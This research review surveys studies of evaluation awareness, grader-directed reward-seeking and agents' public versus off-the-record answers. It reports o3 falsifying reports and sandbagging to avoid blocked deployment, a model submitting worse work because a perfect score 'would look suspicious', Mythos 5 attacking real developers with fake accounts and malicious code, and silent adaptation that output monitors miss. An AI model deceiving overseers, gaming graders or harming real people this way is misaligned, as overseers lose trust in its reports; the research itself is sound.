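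Both models leaned further towards concealment when the manager reading the trader's report did not already know about the tip, by 33 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. These figures are averages over two wordings of the question, and with one of them the effect almost vanished in Qwen.

Three changes to an experiment would help to separate the possible causes of an agent's refusal to back down:

| Change to the experiment | Defending a visible answer | Enacting a role with a career | Holding a position on its merits |
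|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's earlier answer from its input | Resistance falls | Resistance falls | Resistance remains |
| Keep the answer, but remove the career from the instructions | Resistance remains | Resistance falls | Resistance remains |
| Keep the career, but replace the answer with a wrong one | Resistance remains | Resistance remains | Resistance falls |

Removing an agent's earlier answer also weakens the role it is playing, because a character who doesn't know what they said has no earlier statement to stay consistent with. Some experiments on agents in groups hide earlier answers under peer pressure or give agents careers in their prompts. Replacing the earlier answer works only if the question has a correct answer. For a matter of judgement, researchers could vary the strength of the evidence instead.

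Real agents may well judge an answer on its merits in some cases but not in others. In the even-number task, which Gemma found trivial, it corrected the wrong answer about three quarters of the time and let it stand the rest of the time.

The Gemini agent on the promotion committee may also have been influenced by both what it owed its sponsor and its own earlier votes. Those public votes stayed in its input, so each vote for the candidate may have made the next one more likely, regardless of the debt. Deleting them from the input would show how much of its later support came from them.

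### Commitments without memory

People can also be consistent without an audience. In a 2007 experiment cited by Kumaran and colleagues, Jazayeri and Movshon asked people to judge the general direction of a field of moving dots and then to estimate it exactly. The estimates leaned towards the first judgement. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping other possibilities in mind.

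A person who makes a statement normally remembers it, even if nobody mentions it again. Kumaran and colleagues note that their hidden condition would be impossible with human participants, because they can't obtain a person's first answer without leaving a memory of it. An agent usually has no memory of a statement that is no longer in its context, unless another message quotes it or the software saved it in a file.

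The agent may still repeat its answer. With its first answer hidden and no usable advice, Gemma gave the same answer roughly seven times out of eight. This is more like redoing a sum after forgetting the result than standing by an earlier view. Nothing holds the agent to what it said before if the question changes slightly or somebody disagrees.

Human commitments are also hard to alter. In the jar experiment, the observed voters could not make the observer forget which colour they had first reported. Whoever controls an agent's harness decides whether its input includes an earlier statement, and can change the statement's content or the name attached to it. The other participants may keep the full transcript and hold the agent to a promise that is no longer in its input.

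## Awareness of being evaluated and reasoning about graders

A grader is the person, model or program that scores a model's output. Unlike a user's opinions, an assigned role or the model's own earlier words, the grader often doesn't appear in the model's input. The model may still adapt its answer to a grader if it has learned to expect one.

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated recognition that it may be under test. Suppose a tester asks a model to tidy the accounts of an invented company and plants evidence of fraud in them. Four different things might happen:

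- The model represents the situation as a test, meaning that its internal activity differs from its activity in an ordinary conversation.
- It states in its chain of thought that this looks like a test.
- It reasons about what the grader rewards, for example that reporting the fraud will probably score well.
- It acts on this, and reports a fraud that it would otherwise have ignored.

A model can do some of these without the others, so each needs its own measurement. For example, it might write that the company is obviously fictional and then do what it would have done anyway.

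### Looking inside and reading the output

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read one property from them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences in activations gave a direction v, scaled to length one. The score of any new prompt with activations a is then

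s = a · v.

If v had two numbers instead of thousands, it might be (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (2, 1) would then score 2.0, and one with activations (1, −1) would score −0.2. The second prompt looks more like a test because its score is lower.

Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on real ChatGPT conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark, using six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic, style and length, and picking the best layer makes the result look better. But the prompts used to build the probe differed only in their framing, and random directions separated the two kinds of text less well.

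Heidari and colleagues measured the models' stated awareness of testing by having GPT-5.4 score 3,000 outputs from each model, from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). Every model scored 0 on at least 93.9% of its outputs. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a statement about testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than a random direction could produce.

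Steering tests whether the internal direction affects what a model writes. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it generates text. In three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, steering towards evaluation raised the average score for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The fourth gave irregular results and sometimes empty answers. The direction can therefore influence whether a model mentions a test, even though its level without steering poorly predicts when the model will do so.

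A monitor that only reads output could miss a model that recognises a test and adapts without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently under evaluation. Researchers built separate probes for recognising the situation and for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition probe made the model act more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in statements about testing. Because the model was specially trained, the result shows that silent adaptation is possible but not how common it is.

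### Reasoning about oversight during o3's training

The Olmo models that Heidari and colleagues tested already distinguished tests from conversations after pre-training, and the distinction became clearer in the first stage of post-training. Whether the models state this distinction may depend more on a later stage, reinforcement learning with automatic rewards.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for such reasoning in OpenAI's o3 at a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of runs in which o3 stated that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training at this stage had included no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

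They also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, such as hidden checks that might run on its code. In tabletop games, the word describes using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. A model can metagame without having decided whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and its guesses about what earns reward may be wrong. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

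Reasoning about evaluation also increased in a task where the length of the chain of thought hardly changed, so longer chains of thought don't explain the increase. In another task, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop its developers from deploying it, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block deployment, so it seems to have grown where it could be useful.

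Some of this reasoning was also hard to spot. Over training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these references.

Metagaming was far rarer in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These two rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models, and one rate counts conversations while the other counts turns. Neither rate is directly comparable to the 20.6%, which counts only statements about alignment tests. An artificial dilemma with a supervisor and a forbidden shortcut also gives a model much more to reason about than a request to fix a bug.

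More metagaming did not consistently come with better or worse behaviour. In one task, o3 privately answered a survey about its own upgrades and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the beginning.

The released o3, which had gone through safety training, metagamed and misbehaved less than the late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) in one task and more in another. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the task where high scores would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the first result meant that the model had stopped reasoning about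 its graders or had only stopped writing the reasoning down.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An honest model and one that acts to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. Reading the chain of thought only partly helps, since it can omit beliefs that affect the model's behaviour and include beliefs that don't. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. They measure this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes.

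Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as part of a test. In one example that Højmark and colleagues give, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, puts the belief into the weights instead:

1. They choose two equally good ways of doing something. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
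2. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A language model turns this into thousands of news articles, style guides, papers and other documents. The documents state what each party prefers, but never show an AI model acting on it, because the trained model might just copy that behaviour.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
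4. They give both copies the same coding tasks, with neither preference in the prompt.
5. They compare how often each copy writes comprehensions.

The basic measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the rate of comprehensions. If the first copy writes them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +50 points and the model sides with the grader. If the figures are the other way round, it sides with users. A model that responds to neither party has a gap of zero.

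The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing, and write comprehensions to please users. Højmark and colleagues saw this in early trials with one model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After they taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

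A rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction, so for most of the coding results they compare log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 90% to 96%.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

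### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

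Comprehensions and loops are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty as the subject. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete its task. Beforehand, one copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

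| Checkpoint, without safety training | Taught that the grader rewards task completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents saying that the grader rewards completion had little effect. The documents saying that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Plausibly, reinforcement learning had already taught the checkpoint to expect a reward for finishing.

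Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, whatever the grader rewarded. This is a good reason to compare the copies with each other rather than look at either rate alone. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

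This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that the released o3 had the same weakness, since safety training came later. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party.

Related signs have appeared in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. Learning to cheat may strengthen the tendency. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports an average gap on comprehensions of 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests.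 A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

Reward-seeking requires the model to represent its grader, whereas approval-seeking can be just a habit. Of the AI mechanisms, reward-seeking is therefore the closest to the engineer asking herself what the town would think.

### Does awareness make models behave better?

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) examined the common assumption that a model behaves better when it is being tested. They edited the weights of three open models to make them reason more or less about being tested. They then gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a Stanford University transcript, and counted how often it carried them out.

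| Model | Unedited | Edited towards test awareness | Edited away from test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 22% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 28% | 9% |

More awareness of being evaluated made two of the models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests, possibly because they were trying to please an examiner or because a test has no real consequences. QwQ-32B also complied far more often, 70% of the time, when the forged transcript was from "Test University". Qwen3-32B's compliance instead doubled when the edit suppressed its awareness, which is the pattern people usually worry about. The edits made no significant difference on two other sets of harmful requests, where a language model judged long written answers.

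The model's view of what is being tested may explain part of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) distinguishes two thoughts that appear in chains of thought: that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions, and that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it framed the test as a capability test. To check that the framing was a cause, the researchers inserted such thoughts at the start of the reasoning in runs that had not mentioned testing. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. A single measure of awareness would mix these two opposite effects.

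Another difficulty is that an edit meant to change awareness may change conduct directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons (single numbers within a layer) whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and the rest of the same chain of thought. They then held those neurons at their usual level. Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut the share of chains of thought that mentioned a test from 13–52%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

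In QwQ-32B, fixing larger numbers of these neurons also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, so reduced suspicion of being tested may not explain the drop. On those questions, fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

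Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusal. By comparing the versions, they divided the fall in refusals into three parts:

- The loss of written statements about testing accounted for 4–10%, and the true figure could be zero.
- The neurons' direct push towards refusal accounted for 48–57%.
- The remaining 39–47% is the most that unstated awareness could have contributed.

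About half of the apparent effect of awareness therefore came from tampering with refusal. The same problem may affect earlier steering experiments, including Abdelnabi and Salem's, though it can't explain why suppressing awareness made QwQ-32B more compliant in one study and less compliant in the other. The tasks and edits differed, but if the effect can reverse within a single model, there is little basis for a general rule that awareness makes models safer or more dangerous.

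### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

Awareness of a test can also serve as an excuse. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

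iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a chain of thought in which the model judged that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, "is genuinely real". The model still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

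This edit did not lower the attack rate, as it should have if a belief that the target was simulated had caused the attacks. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, but never gave invalid reasons for thinking that they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The reasons may have come after the choice, like those that Shkolnikov's models gave for a random answer.

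Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model claims in its reasoning that nothing is real. Their experiments covered only cyber tests, and the replays were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was correct.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In a simulation that Anthropic based on an incident with Mythos 5, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. How often each model mentions a test can't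 settle this, since such statements were a poor guide to what Mythos 5 did.

### Socially desirable answers

Forging transcripts and attacking software are extreme tests, and personality questionnaires are a milder one. Psychologists have long known that people adjust their answers to these questionnaires to make a good impression, which they call socially desirable responding.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, studied it in nine models. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered every questionnaire under two instructions, to be honest and to make the best possible impression. For each trait, they measured

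d = average shift towards the desirable end / standard deviation of the shifts.

If the second instruction raised agreeableness by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, d would be 2. The shifts were consistently large when the models rated statements one at a time. They were much smaller when the models had to compare two equally desirable statements about different traits, since neither choice made a better impression. The comparisons still recovered most of the differences between the invented people.

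Okada and colleagues told the models to fake, so their main result shows that models can identify and produce answers that look good, but not whether they do so unasked. They cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, which found that models recognised when they were being evaluated with a personality questionnaire and shifted towards desirable answers. Training a model to be helpful and inoffensive would also produce flattering answers, but that training alone should do so whether or not the model recognises the questionnaire.

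### Verdicts and reputations

If a grader can't tell right answers from merely plausible ones, a reward-seeking model has an incentive to write something plausible. Its position is much like that of the engineer whose town never learns the truth about the dam. In both cases, reliable checking removes the conflict between being right and appearing right, but only while the checking lasts.

But the town judges the engineer, whereas a grader judges an output. A program that runs tests on code doesn't evaluate the model that wrote it, and it can score the next answer without any record of this one. In training, the score has a lasting effect because it changes the weights, but this doesn't require anyone to believe anything about the model.

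A grader that scores each output separately doesn't form a lasting opinion of the model, as colleagues of thirty years do of each other. A reward-seeking model should therefore be as sensitive to the grader on its thousandth task as on its first, and a good record shouldn't protect it from the effects of one bad answer. Researchers could test this by varying whether a model believes its grader can see its earlier work.

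Some evaluations do contribute to a lasting opinion of the model. When developers use test scores to decide whether to release a model, they are unsure what it is like, its answers inform them, and it still exists after the test. The task in which high scores would block deployment had this structure. The released o3 sometimes deliberately did badly on it, hiding its ability, whereas a careerist would usually show it off. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and submitted a worse solution on purpose because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was reasoning about what an observer might infer from the score. This is much closer to reputation than reasoning about a simple scoring program, which can't become suspicious.

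Evaluation awareness doesn't easily explain why the Gemini agent on the promotion committee answered differently in public and off the record. The researchers could read both answers, and the scenario looked equally artificial in both, so recognising a test should have affected them equally. Guessing the test's purpose might have affected them differently, because an offer to speak off the record strongly suggests that a different answer is expected, and a model that reasons about graders could supply one. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics, and Feng and colleagues draw the same comparison with studies of people. Experiments that tell debating agents they are being observed have this problem too, because telling them may also reveal what the researchers are looking for.

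## What agents say in public, off the record and under observation

The Gemini agent's run on the promotion committee was one of 750 in which Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues compared public and off-the-record answers.

Each run placed two copies of one model in one of three situations. One was the promotion committee. In another, two co-authors decided whether to submit a paper before finishing their experiments, and in the third, a coalition of environmental groups decided whether to endorse a climate bill with vague enforcement. One agent always depended on the other, and the researchers applied their changes to this junior agent.

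The runs differed in a few lines of background. In some, the background gave the junior agent an incentive to agree with the senior agent. For example, the sponsor had once rescued the junior manager's promotion, or the senior co-author would soon lead the committee deciding the junior author's tenure. In others, it gave the junior agent a further reason to hold its own position, such as having once lost a discovery to a rival group by waiting too long to publish. The remaining runs had no added background. No prompt told an agent to agree, to persuade anyone or to look after its career.

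With no added background, the junior agent's public and off-the-record votes differed 2.8% of the time. With background that reinforced its position, they differed 0.5% of the time. When it stood to gain from agreeing, they differed 39.9% of the time. The senior agent's two votes almost never differed, even in those runs.

The table shows how often the junior agent's two votes differed. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

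| Model | No added background | Benefit already received | Benefit or judgement to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 5% | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20% | 21% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 13% | 12% |
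| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 9% |

Each percentage is based on about 75 answers from 15 runs, and the five answers within a run share a history, so a ten-point gap between two models may well be due to chance. The gap between the top four models and the rest is too large to be explained by chance.

### Which way the votes split

A difference between two votes doesn't reveal which of them sided with the senior agent. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report how often each did. Since there were only two options, the junior agent sided with the senior one in both answers in a share of cases equal to

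(p + q − d) / 2,

where p is the rate of agreement in public, q the rate off the record, and d how often the two votes differed. Averaged over the ten models when agreement paid, p was 49%, q was 18% and d was 40%. The votes therefore combined roughly as follows.

| The junior agent sided with the senior agent | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In neither answer | 47% |
| Only in public | 35% |
| In both answers | 13% |
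| Only off the record | 4% |

In most splits, an agent conceded in public and objected in confidence, but about one in nine were the reverse. In one run, Grok 4 insisted on formal criteria in front of the sponsor, then supported the promotion off the record out of gratitude for past help. When the benefit lay in the future, DeepSeek V3.2 more often objected in public and conceded in confidence than the other way around. As the junior author, it wrote in confidence that its actual view was to delay the paper, because the senior co-author had influence over its tenure. The career motive shaped this confidential answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that answering in confidence removes such motives.

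The 13% had moved in both answers, since junior agents with no added background hardly ever sided with the senior ones in either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of splits, but when it faced future consequences it sided with the senior agent in 36% of public answers and 27% of confidential ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in a third of both, and so had no splits. When comparing models, a low rate of splits can therefore mean that an agent kept its position, that it gave way in both answers, or that it found the senior agent's arguments convincing.

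Some off-the-record answers did not express a settled view. In one run with GPT-OSS-120B, the public and off-the-record answers switched together from delaying the paper to submitting it, then switched back. They differed only in the last round.

Agents' reasons differed less between their public and off-the-record answers than their votes did. In one climate-bill run, DeepSeek V3.2 called the bill's enforcement weak in both answers. In public it endorsed the bill and treated the weakness as something to fix afterward, while off the record it gave the weakness as a reason to refuse. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues removed the votes and had a classifier compare the remaining text. It found contradictions in 19.4% of pairs when agents stood to gain from agreeing, up from 2.1% with no added background. Questionnaire ratings also differed less than the votes. When agents filled in a questionnaire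 in public and in confidence, their ratings fell on opposite sides of neutral only 6.6% of the time, up from 2.6%.

### How much the prompt supplied

Some of the prompts came close to telling the agents to protect a career, though none did so outright. One told the junior manager that the sponsor would soon help to assess the manager's own readiness for promotion, and that opposing the candidate on the record could affect that assessment. The role description also supplied the private objection, saying that on the evidence alone the manager would lean towards waiting. The model therefore already had a motive for its public answer and an opinion for its private one, and only had to use each in the right place. The result is much what we would expect from a model playing a character who has a career.

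The script doesn't explain all the results. The junior author's role described someone who weighs speed against rigour, with no stated leaning on this paper, yet the co-author scenario produced the largest splits of the three. In two scenarios, the background that reinforced the junior agent's position also warned that open opposition could harm its standing, but the votes hardly ever split. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the career risk in one of its confidential answers there and still opposed the promotion in both. However, those passages also warned that supporting a bad decision would bring criticism, so both choices carried risks. The models seem to have responded to the balance of those risks rather than merely to the word "career".

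The hint in an offer of confidentiality didn't by itself make the agents' public and confidential votes differ, because they received the same offer in every condition and their votes rarely differed unless they stood to gain from agreeing. It is harder to rule out that the hint and the incentive together had this effect. When a story gives someone a reason to hide an opinion and then invites them to speak in confidence, it suggests that they should now reveal a different opinion. A better control would change who reads the answer without mentioning secrecy, for instance by saying that the sponsor has left the company or that an unconnected colleague will read it.

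The software always prompted the model for its off-the-record answer before its public one. This order can't explain the difference between the two answers, because the model had no record of the first when it wrote the second. With people, the order would be a serious flaw, since someone who has just confided a doubt may speak differently afterwards.

The agent's own earlier public votes can't explain all of the splits either, because splits were common in the climate scenario in round one, before the agent had voted.

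The senior agents serve as a comparison because nothing in their background rewarded agreement. Their votes did not change, but they were sometimes more candid in confidence. Claude Opus 4.6, as chair of the coalition, conceded privately that its compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". Being assigned to advocate something seems to be enough to make an agent admit less in public than in private, even without any threat to its standing.

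The experiment gives good evidence that many models change what they write for another party when they are described as depending on it, but not that this description makes their public answers worse.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

The sponsor in those experiments had a known preference and power over the junior agent. A notice that someone is monitoring a conversation usually involves neither, and its effects appear to be much weaker.

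Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 ten-round debates among four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They changed only what the opening instructions said about observers. They measured the length of the messages and the variety of the vocabulary, defined as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table shows how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

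| What the agents read about observers | Rise in vocabulary ratio | Average message, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| They are under the same monitoring, by nobody in particular | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is monitoring them, with no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring | 17.7% | 1,239 |

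After correction for multiple comparisons, only the highest and lowest vocabulary figures differed significantly from each other. The difference between watched and unwatched agents, the comparison in the paper's title, was not significant. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also argue that the agents reacted more strongly to human monitors than to an AI auditor, but that difference is well within what chance could produce. The statistical evidence for an effect on length is much stronger, though the effect is about 3%.

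The researchers repeated four of the conditions in a second batch of debates, and three of the four averages matched the first batch to a tenth of a percentage point. This is more puzzling than reassuring, because independent batches with this much variation would rarely agree so closely.

Even if the vocabulary effect is real, we can infer little from it about honesty or accuracy. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the debates and found the same philosophical positions, argued at a similar level, in every condition. The monitored agents used more numbered lists and headings, but the emotional tone didn't change measurably.

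One test of honesty is whether a model discloses a hint it was given. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a usually correct user believed the answer was B. Some models also read a notice that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning, with a request to make it accurate. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their responses without the notice and 21.8% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

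GPT-5.2, the model in the consciousness debates, mentioned hints 2.0% of the time without the notice and 0.5% with it, so observation didn't make it more forthcoming, whatever the effect on its vocabulary. The average obscures changes in individual models. Disclosure rose from 7.0% to 15.0% for Claude Opus 4 and from 3.3% to 9.6% for GLM-4.7, but fell for several others. With 11 models and about 200 questions each per condition, a few changes of this size may be due to chance, but the notice may also have worked on some models and not on others. Stronger wordings raised disclosure by at most 6.3 percentage points.

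Mehta detected disclosure by searching for words such as "hint" and "verified" and common phrases such as "note that", so some responses may count as disclosures without mentioning the hint. The disclosure rate of about 21% is therefore doubtful, but the error should affect both conditions about equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

Asking directly had a far larger effect. When told to look for hints and report them, models mentioned the hints every time. They also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. This casts doubt on another of Mehta's results, that models admitted having noticed the hint in 99.4% of follow-up answers. The follow-up question asked whether they had noticed any hints, and models that report hints where there are none may simply say yes.

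The monitoring notice told the models they had a reader, but not what that reader would reward. The late checkpoint of o3 suggests that this missing information may matter more than being watched, because its honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader's preferences.

### Reading a premise that nobody stated

A model still writes an off-the-record answer for a reader described to it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for something that no participant had written.

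Ni and Zou tested models on facts that take two steps to recall. To name the country where Marie Curie was born, for example, a model can first retrieve Warsaw and then Poland. They call the intermediate fact, here Warsaw, the bridge, and it never appears in the conversation. The model first answers alone. Three scripted peers, playing Asch's confederates, then all assert the same wrong answer, such as Italy, taken from a true fact about someone else. Finally, a moderator asks the model to answer again.

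Ni and Zou read the model's activations just before the second answer begins, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly activations like those at a given layer typically push the model towards producing that token. Their score is the share of readings in which the bridge ranked in the top 100, out of at least 128,000 tokens, minus the share in which an unrelated bridge did. If Warsaw made the top 100 in 90% of readings and an unrelated city did in 5%, the score would be 0.85. For each model, they fixed the layers and the hypotheses before collecting the test data.

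The second stage used only questions the model had answered correctly by itself. In the main experiment the model could see its first answer, and in a follow-up the words "(answer submitted)" replaced it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score of those that gave in, visible | Bridge score of those that gave in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
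| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had just adopted the majority's answer still represented the premise of their own first answer. Llama barely did so when its first answer was visible, but did when that answer was hidden.

Qwen3.5-4B nearly always resisted a unanimous majority when it could see its own earlier answer, and nearly always gave in when that line was hidden. The size of this effect is surprising, but its direction is not, since Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its own answer makes Gemma 3 12B stick to it even without peers. Llama moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because it used a different prompt format. Developers who drop earlier answers from the input to save space may therefore make agreement between agents more or less informative.

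### Why a represented premise is not a belief

Even when the peers spoke first and the model then answered for the first time, the agents that gave in scored between 0.21 and 0.50. They had no earlier answer of their own, so these scores may not reflect a private opinion that survived the pressure. The model can work out the bridge from the question while it writes down a peer's answer, much as a person can notice what 7 times 8 is while copying out a wrong total.

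The agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer. A person can't have been born in both Warsaw and Milan, so if representing a premise meant believing it, these agents would on average have believed two incompatible things. Ni and Zou did not test whether individual agents represented both at once. The representation of Milan may also reflect only association, since many Italian cities fit the answer "Italy".

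If the premise were a suppressed opinion, strengthening it should bring back the original answer. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the bridge's direction to the activations. At the best setting, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error meet. Gemma and Llama showed no comparable effect. The premise therefore seems usable in the Qwen models, but its role in Gemma and Llama is unknown.

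The internal readings also didn't reveal more accurate answers that the agents were withholding. In free debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou compared a vote among the answers that the lens ranked highest with a vote among the written answers. In the first round after the agents had read each other, the written vote was at least as accurate in all four models.

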